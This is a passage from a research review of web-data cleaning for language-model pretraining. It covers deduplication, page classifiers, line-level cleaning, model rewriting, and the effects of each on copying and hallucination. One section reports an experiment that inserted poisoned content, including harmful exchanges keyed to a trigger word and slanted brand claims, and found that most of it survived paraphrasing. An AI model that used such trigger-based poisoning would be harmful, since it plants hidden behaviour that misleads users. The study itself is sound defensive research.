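The best evidence that cleaning changes what a model writes comes from Lee and colleagues, whose C4 model often copied advertisements. They also trained models on two cleaned versions of C4, one with near-duplicate pages removed, using MinHash and a further check, and the other with repeated passages of at least 50 tokens removed. The table shows how much of its output each model copied, by the measure described earlier, after one pass through the data.

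| Prompt | Original C4 | Near-duplicate pages removed | Repeated passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Opening of a text with duplicates in C4 | 35.9% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Opening of a text without duplicates | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |

The drop without a prompt is large given that the first method removed only 3% of the pages and the second only 7% of the tokens. The models trained on the deduplicated text also predicted new text about as well as the original model, and sometimes better.

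Models trained on deduplicated text still copied more when the prompt came from a text with duplicates. Carlini and colleagues also tested these models and suggest that deduplication had missed some near-copies.

Lee and colleagues' reading of the samples suggests that most of the copied text was advertising. If so, the deduplicated models probably copied far fewer adverts too. But deduplication left one copy of each promotional page in the corpus, and the experiment doesn't show how often these models still wrote promotional text.

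Deduplication can also remove useful text. Lee and colleagues point out that statements of who wrote or said something often recur across pages. Deleting the repeats could leave a model with the content but not its source.

Deduplication can raise the share of advertising. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated across all 96 crawls, starting with the newest, which removed as much as 90% of the text from the oldest crawls. They then trained one model on the text that had survived from a 2013 crawl and another on the text that had been removed from it. The model trained on the surviving text did worse. When they read the surviving text, they found more adverts, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted text than in the removed text.

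A likely reason is that good articles stay online, so later crawls contain them and the software deletes the older copies. A spam page that soon vanishes has no later copy, so the software keeps it. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each crawl separately, which gave better test scores.

### Classifiers that choose whole pages

After rules and deduplication, many developers use a classifier to choose the best pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to do this and got the best results from a fairly simple one. They trained a fast text classifier to tell random web pages apart from a set of example instructions and answers and popular Reddit explanations, then kept the 10% of pages most like that set. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, this raised the average score on 22 tests from 27.5 to 30.2. With a larger model, keeping 15% or 20% of the pages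 gave lower scores than keeping 10%.

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 score the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 and trained a small model to predict those scores. They kept pages that scored at least 3, which cut the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 33% to 37%.

The scoring instructions explicitly allow clutter. A page can earn its first point even if it contains advertisements, and its third even if it includes "some extraneous information". This makes sense if the aim is to find pages that teach something, and it fits the earlier finding that both classifiers remove many spam and product pages. But a high score doesn't show that a page is free of adverts.

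Both classifiers keep or discard whole pages, so they can remove the newsletter line from the soup page only by discarding the recipe too. *Olmo 3* also repeated the highest-scoring pages during training, which repeated any clutter on them.

Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReScraper*, make the same criticism of whole-page rules. They had a large language model judge 5,000 pages, and it considered between 31% and 65% of the rejected pages worth keeping, depending on the rule. The model's judgements may be wrong, but they suggest that the rules discard a lot of good text while letting clutter through on the pages they accept.

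### Cleaning line by line

In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) measured what ordinary cleaning leaves in web pages. They took 20,000 documents from FineWeb, which had already been through the rules and deduplication described above. They used GPT-4o mini to label each of the 328,472 lines, with the neighbouring lines as context.

| Type of line | Share of lines |
|---|---|
| Clean | 86.24% |
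| Formatting, style and errors | 4.00% |
| References and citations | 2.67% |
| Promotion and spam | 2.23% |
| Contact and identification details | 1.19% |
| Navigation and interface | 1.01% |
| Technical details and metadata | 1.00% |
| Legal and administrative text | 0.91% |
| Offensive or inappropriate text | 0.74% |

Promotion and navigation together make up 3.2% of the lines, or about one line for every two documents, though they are probably not spread that evenly. Their share of tokens may well be lower, because menu entries tend to be short. Two people checked the labels on 726 lines, and their agreement with the model was moderate to good, with an average kappa of 0.70. This makes the labels more reliable than the artefact labels in *Essential-Web*, where kappa was 0.27.

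GPT-4o mini would have been too expensive to run on the full sample of 10 billion tokens, so Henriksson and colleagues trained a smaller classifier on its labels. The classifier's most common error was labelling poor lines as clean, which protects good text but leaves clutter behind. It also scores each line separately, without using the surrounding text. One of the lines it rated cleanest, at 0.97 out of 1, is an invitation to visit and share impressions. Read on its own, that line is a good sentence, and so is the newsletter line.

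They removed either 8% or 25% of the text, depending on how strict they made the classifier, and trained small GPT-2 models on each version and on the original. The models trained on cleaned text reached the original model's best HellaSwag score about 6,000 steps earlier in a run of about 19,000 steps, which reduced training time by 32%.

The gain in accuracy was small. Both cleaned models finished at about 0.31, and the paper reports an improvement of "0.1 points". That figure can't be on the same scale from 0 to 1, because the original model would then have scored 0.21, worse than guessing among four answers. Henriksson and colleagues did not compare their method with deleting the same amount of text at random, or check whether the cleaned models wrote fewer adverts.

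Newer systems use a small language model to edit the page. In *UltraX*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one to write short commands that delete lines, replace phrases or insert missing text, and another program carries them out. This takes much less computation than having a model write out the whole page again, and it leaves the remaining sentences untouched. On all five corpora tested, models with a billion parameters had the highest average test scores when trained on text cleaned this way, although the gains were only a few per cent.

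ReScraper also replaces the text extractor. Its 0.6-billion-parameter model receives all the visible text of a page as numbered lines. It first lists the lines that aren't main content, then keeps, edits, deletes or rewrites what is left. For the soup page, it would ideally list lines 1, 5, 6, 9 and 10 for removal. The model could recognise the newsletter line from its position between two cooking steps, whereas matching against a list of phrases can't use position.

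Yu and colleagues cleaned the same 18 million pages in several ways and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the results.

| Cleaning method | Tokens left | Average score on 22 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None, after text extraction | 17.7 billion | 22.5 |
| C4's rules | 5.1 billion | 21.4 |
| FineWeb's rules | 5.2 billion | 23.0 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 7.0 billion | 25.3 |
| UltraX | 10.8 billion | 26.2 |
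| ReScraper | 7.4 billion | 27.3 |

The model trained on text cleaned with C4's rules did worse than the one trained on uncleaned text. C4's rules left so little text that the model had to repeat it almost six times to reach the 28.8 billion tokens used to train every model, and the loss of variety may have outweighed the benefit of cleaner pages. But the amount of text doesn't explain every difference, because RefinedWeb's rules left about as much as ReScraper did, and the model trained on that text still scored two points lower.

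### Rewriting pages with a model

Developers also use language models to rewrite messy web pages completely as fluent prose, often in the style of an encyclopedia. This might seem the most thorough form of cleaning, because the only original wording left is what the model repeats.

Graf and colleagues tested what unwanted text survives paraphrasing. They inserted four kinds into web documents that had already passed quality filters, split each document into passages of at most 225 words, and asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each passage in high-quality English like that of Wikipedia.

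| Inserted text | Documents | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| A question answered with 256 random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word as its own answer | 310 | 1.0% |
| A harmful exchange with a meaningless trigger word | 300 | Trigger 6.7%, harmful content 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than its rival | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed almost all the gibberish and word-for-word repetition, but about two thirds of the slanted claims survived. Those claims had appeared in a question-and-answer layout, which only 34.3% of the documents kept after rewriting. Rewriting is therefore much better at removing surface artefacts than false or biased content.

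The result is unsurprising, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original and Graf and colleagues did not ask the model to check facts or remove promotion. A different prompt might have removed more of the claims, but the model would have had to recognise them as false or slanted, which is harder than recognising a string of random characters.

They also did not test ordinary page clutter. A navigation menu would probably disappear in a paraphrase because it has no meaning to preserve. But a model asked to write like Wikipedia might turn the newsletter line into a statement that 40,000 home cooks receive the site's weekly recipe. This would remove the request to sign up but leave an unchecked advertising claim in the corpus, now written in the style of an encyclopedia.

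ReScraper rewrites only pages that have some educational value but that it would otherwise delete. Its training examples for this step came from RePro, a 2025 rewriting model that was rewarded during training for staying faithful to the source. Yu and colleagues show that their method improves test scores, and Zhao and colleagues show the same for UltraX, but neither group counted adverts or menus in the trained models' output. We therefore don't know whether training on their text makes a model produce less of this clutter.

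The reward for faithfulness matters because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a model that rewrites text can hallucinate, and the hallucinations would then become training data for the next model. But a faithful rewriter also preserves the errors in its source. If a page repeats the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, a faithful rewrite will repeat it too.

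## Does cleaning the data reduce false statements?

Whether cleaning should reduce false statements depends on what causes them. If models copy false claims from the web, deleting those claims should help. If models invent facts because the corpus states the real ones too rarely, cleaning helps only if it makes the real ones easier to learn. Removing junk could do that by leaving the model more capacity for useful facts, as it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, though labelling the good sources also recovered much of the capacity lost to junk. But if a filter deletes a page full of adverts that is also the only page with someone's birthday, that birthday becomes harder to learn.

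Deduplication can help with copied errors. If 50 sites reprint a paragraph with the wrong date for a battle, and five independently written pages give the right date, deduplication leaves one copy of the wrong date and five of the right one. The models in Krestnikov's experiments usually favoured whichever answer was more common, so a model trained on the deduplicated data should be more likely to give the right date.

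### When every fact appears once

Removing duplicates harms a model's recall of facts that a corpus repeats only by copying. Suppose 100 training examples each state one fact, with 10 facts appearing once and 30 appearing three times. If a developer keeps a single copy of each fact, 40 examples remain, and the model sees the 30 repeated facts only as often as the other 10.

| | Original text | One copy of each fact |
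|---|---|---|
| Facts that appear once | 10 | 40 |
| Facts that appear three times | 30 | 0 |
| Training examples | 100 | 40 |
| Singleton rate | 10% | 100% |

Leaving out the small terms, Kalai and Vempala's bound implies that a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate at least 10% of the time with the first text and 100% of the time with the second, even though the second still contains all 40 facts. This is because the bound describes a model that matches its source. If a source never repeats itself, its next statement is always new, so a model that imitated it perfectly would never state any of the facts it had learned. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, since it assumes independent examples and removing copies makes them dependent, so the 100% shows the direction of the effect and is not a forecast.

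Real deduplication also removes much less, because it compares wording rather than facts. If an encyclopedia entry, an obituary and an interview all give the same birthday, the software will keep all three. The facts at risk are those found only in a single passage that many sites reprint, such as a press release. It is unclear how many facts depend on such copying.

### Repeating examples on purpose

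Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by training models only on true text and controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records that listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can switch between records partway through and credit a film to the wrong director. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

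They then fine-tuned four older language models (two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2) on invented biographies, with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less at lower rates. But every training set had 10,000 examples, so a lower rate also meant fewer different biographies to learn. There were at least 9,980 at the 99.8% rate and at most 5,775 at the 15.5% rate. Part of the improvement may have come from the task being easier.

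Next, Miao and Kearns kept the singleton rate fixed and deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating a random 5% of the examples up to ten times. In T5-Small, at a singleton rate of about 28%, repetition in the last third of training reduced hallucinations by roughly 40%. The GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, improved by 8 to 10%, and only when the repetition came at the start. Late repetition made them hallucinate more. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models.

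Miao and Kearns conclude that their findings challenge the assumption that deduplication always helps. Their evidence is indirect, because they added copies to small artificial datasets and did not test a deduplicated web corpus.

Miao and Kearns measured hallucination by letting the models write freely and counting the false statements. A model that has trained on some biographies many times will tend to write about those people, which lowers the rate of false statements even if the model knows no more about anyone else. When the researchers asked T5-Small for particular facts, its accuracy stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition, while a model trained without repetition kept improving. Someone who asks about a particular person may therefore gain nothing from the repetition. Miao and Kearns suspect that repeating the singletons would work better than repeating a random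 selection, but they have not tried it.

Researchers can also test the importance of repetition by keeping the text the same and reducing how much a model can learn from each example. Differentially private training does this to protect personal data, by limiting each example's influence and adding noise. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained a 6-billion-parameter model further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without this protection. They then had each version write articles on AI topics that were new to it. An automatic checker found support for 37.7% of the claims after ordinary training and 31.6% after the stricter private training. The privately trained model made things up where it had failed to learn the facts, rather than only leaving them out. In separate experiments that varied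 how often facts appeared, a privately trained model learned a fact only after it had recurred several times.

### What strict filters throw away

Developers choose filters for their average effect, and a rule that works on ordinary prose can remove specialised knowledge. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that a common rule for catching garbled text, which rejects pages with too few alphabetic characters, also rejects technical pages full of formulas. A filter can remove the examples a model most needs, as with the silent clips missing from speech datasets.

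*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from pages that the DCLM quality filter scores low. Each of its 1,094 questions has at least two documented answers. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. A model fails a question if it gives none of the documented answers or adds a wrong one. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b failed on 24.5% of the questions, while Qwen3.5-122B, a model of similar size, failed on 14.5%.

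Different filtering could explain that gap, but so could many other differences between the two models. The test is also an imperfect measure of what filters remove. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources supported each answer, so a model could have learned many of the answers from pages that pass the filter. The strongest models failed on only 2 to 3% of the questions.

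Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether filtering would still help if computing power were unlimited. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest keeping 2.1% of the text. They trained models of several sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text many times. The smallest models did better with most of the filtered versions. But given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version.

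Large enough models even improved when researchers added pages with shuffled words to their training data. This may be because a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris", so it carries some information about the connection between them.

Developers still have good reason to filter. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would overtake a standard filtered version only at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest training runs. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes more moderately that quality filters are mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and that small "golden" selections lack the variety that pretraining needs.

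Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss, which is a poor substitute for counting false statements. In the privacy experiments, the protected model often predicted the text of science articles better than the ordinary model did, but a smaller share of the claims it wrote were correct.

### Is it the data or the size of the model?

Microsoft's Phi models rely heavily on selected and generated text and do poorly on factual questions, though their small size could be the reason. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters. Filtered web pages supplied 15% of its training tokens, rewritten web pages another 15%, and other synthetic text 40%. The rest was mostly code, books and academic papers.

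Before settling on this mixture, Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone. It beat the earlier Phi-3 model of about the same size on most tests, including mathematics and programming, but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages made up half of the text, the gap was 7.7 points. They report that models trained only on synthetic text also hallucinated more, but they give no rate.

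A second experiment gives a cleaner comparison. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each and varied the source of three quarters of the text. The table shows how many points each model scored above or below one trained on the final Phi-4 mixture.

| Source of the varied text | TriviaQA | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | −3.0 | +4.0 |
| Synthetic text and rewritten web pages | −3.7 | +1.2 |
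| Synthetic text and filtered web pages | +6.9 | −0.7 |
| All three in equal parts | +3.3 | −5.4 |

Model size and the amount of training were the same in every row, so neither can explain the 9.9-point difference on TriviaQA between models trained on synthetic text alone and those trained on synthetic text with web pages. Base models seldom decline to answer, so fewer right answers probably means more false ones. However, all the web pages had passed a strict filter, so the comparison shows the effect of leaving out web pages rather than filtering them.

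Rewritten pages did not help here, although they had halved the gap in the larger model. This is a little surprising, because Abdin and colleagues argue that rewriting a fact from a web forum in the style of a chatbot should make the fact easier for the model to use in conversation.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, allow the opposite comparison because the company describes a single training dataset for both. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives their results on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts described earlier, and on PersonQA, which asks about people. The models could not search the web, and they declined to answer the remaining questions.

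| Model | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | PersonQA: right | PersonQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 15.5% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 35.6% | 36.1% |

The larger gpt-oss model answered about twice as many questions correctly, but it also received almost ten times as much computing time. The results of Pan and colleagues also suggest that size matters. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate on their questions fell from 81.4% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 8.5% for the 397-billion-parameter one.

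Both developers attribute false statements to the models' small size. OpenAI states that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. Abdin and colleagues call Phi-4 "fundamentally limited by its size" in this respect, and say it sometimes invents a biography when asked about a made-up but plausible name. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that a later version can also give inaccurate information that sounds plausible.

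Size is not the whole explanation for Phi-4, because its developers found that data had a large effect at a fixed size. There is little basis for blaming strict filtering for gpt-oss's results. The only pretraining filter that OpenAI describes removes harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge, and the model card does not mention synthetic pretraining text.

Phi-4's own SimpleQA score is easy to misread. It scored 3.0, compared with 7.6 for Phi-3 and 5.4 for a Qwen model of the same size, which looks like a heavy cost of its training data. But the score combines two quantities:

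score = 2c / (1 + a)

Here c is the share of all questions the model answers correctly and a is the share it attempts. A score of 3.0% means that Phi-4 got between 1.5% and 3% of the questions right, but you can't tell from the score how many of the others it got wrong. Abdin and colleagues had trained the model to decline questions it could not answer, which can lower this score even as false statements become rarer. They report that Phi-4 scored higher than the Qwen model before post-training.

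### Selecting text for factual accuracy

The most direct test of the false-text explanation would be to remove inaccurate pages from a pretraining corpus, train a model on the rest and count its false statements. Few studies have done anything similar.

In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had a language model count the incorrect factual claims, reasoning steps and reasoning errors on each page of a sample. An AI agent then used these counts to write rules for selecting pages, and improved the rules by training small models on the selected pages. Training on pages selected by the best rule gave a loss of 0.9502 bits per byte on held-out text, about 0.2% lower than the 0.9518 for pages chosen at random.

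Rules based only on how predictable each page was did almost as well, at 0.9504, and the difference is smaller than the normal variation between random selections. The agent used all three counts together, so the gain may have nothing to do with factual errors. The corpus had already been heavily filtered, which probably left less to gain. Meng and colleagues did not measure hallucination.

An accuracy filter may have little to remove on some subjects. Mohri and colleagues matched the keywords of exam questions to pages in Common Crawl and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. Most matching pages neither supported nor refuted it. Astronomy questions averaged 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 refuting ones, medical genetics questions 2.80 and 0.23, and world religions questions 5.89 and 0.

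Based on the astronomy figures, a filter that perfectly identified inaccurate pages would delete one page for every seven questions. A less precise filter that also deleted half of the supporting pages would leave about one supporting page per question. But these are exam subjects with unusual keywords, and a search for pages about miracle diets or cracked knuckles might find far more errors.

*PretrainRL* (2026) attributes factual hallucination to the uneven frequency of facts in the corpus, not to noisy or polluted text. It proposes adding reinforcement learning to pretraining so that the model gives true statements a higher probability. The direct comparisons above are too few to rule out false text as a cause.

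Researchers have tested accuracy filters more directly in fine-tuning. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that training on verified facts reduced hallucination less than training on text that the model had written itself and judged to be true. Filtering the generated text by the model's own judgement also generally worked better than keeping only what verified sources supported. These results fit Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on true but unfamiliar facts can teach a model to hallucinate. Accuracy may still matter in pretraining, where a model learns most of its facts.

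### Looking facts up instead

A model that searches the web or a database while it answers doesn't have to memorise a fact. The fact only needs to appear on one page that the search can find, so the singleton rate of the model's training text matters much less. OpenAI expects browsing to reduce hallucination in the gpt-oss models for this reason. Abdin and colleagues also expect a search engine to reduce hallucination in Phi-4, but not to eliminate factual errors.

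Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) provide some evidence in *From Architecture to Output* that missing knowledge is the problem to solve. They took 111 wrong answers to questions about obscure facts and asked the models separately about the first thing each answer got wrong. The models gave the correct fact in only two cases. They usually lacked the right information, so supplying it is a more direct remedy than cleaning their training data.

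But search results also need cleaning. In another experiment, Sadi and colleagues placed a false statement, such as one naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, among true but unrelated ones. A 2.8-billion-parameter model of the usual design repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 tests, often when it had answered correctly without the text. These were small base models, and the worked examples in their prompts included instructions to answer only from the text, so a current assistant might repeat the falsehood less often. Still, a single bad page can determine the answer when a search puts it in the prompt, even though it would have had almost no effect among trillions of training tokens.
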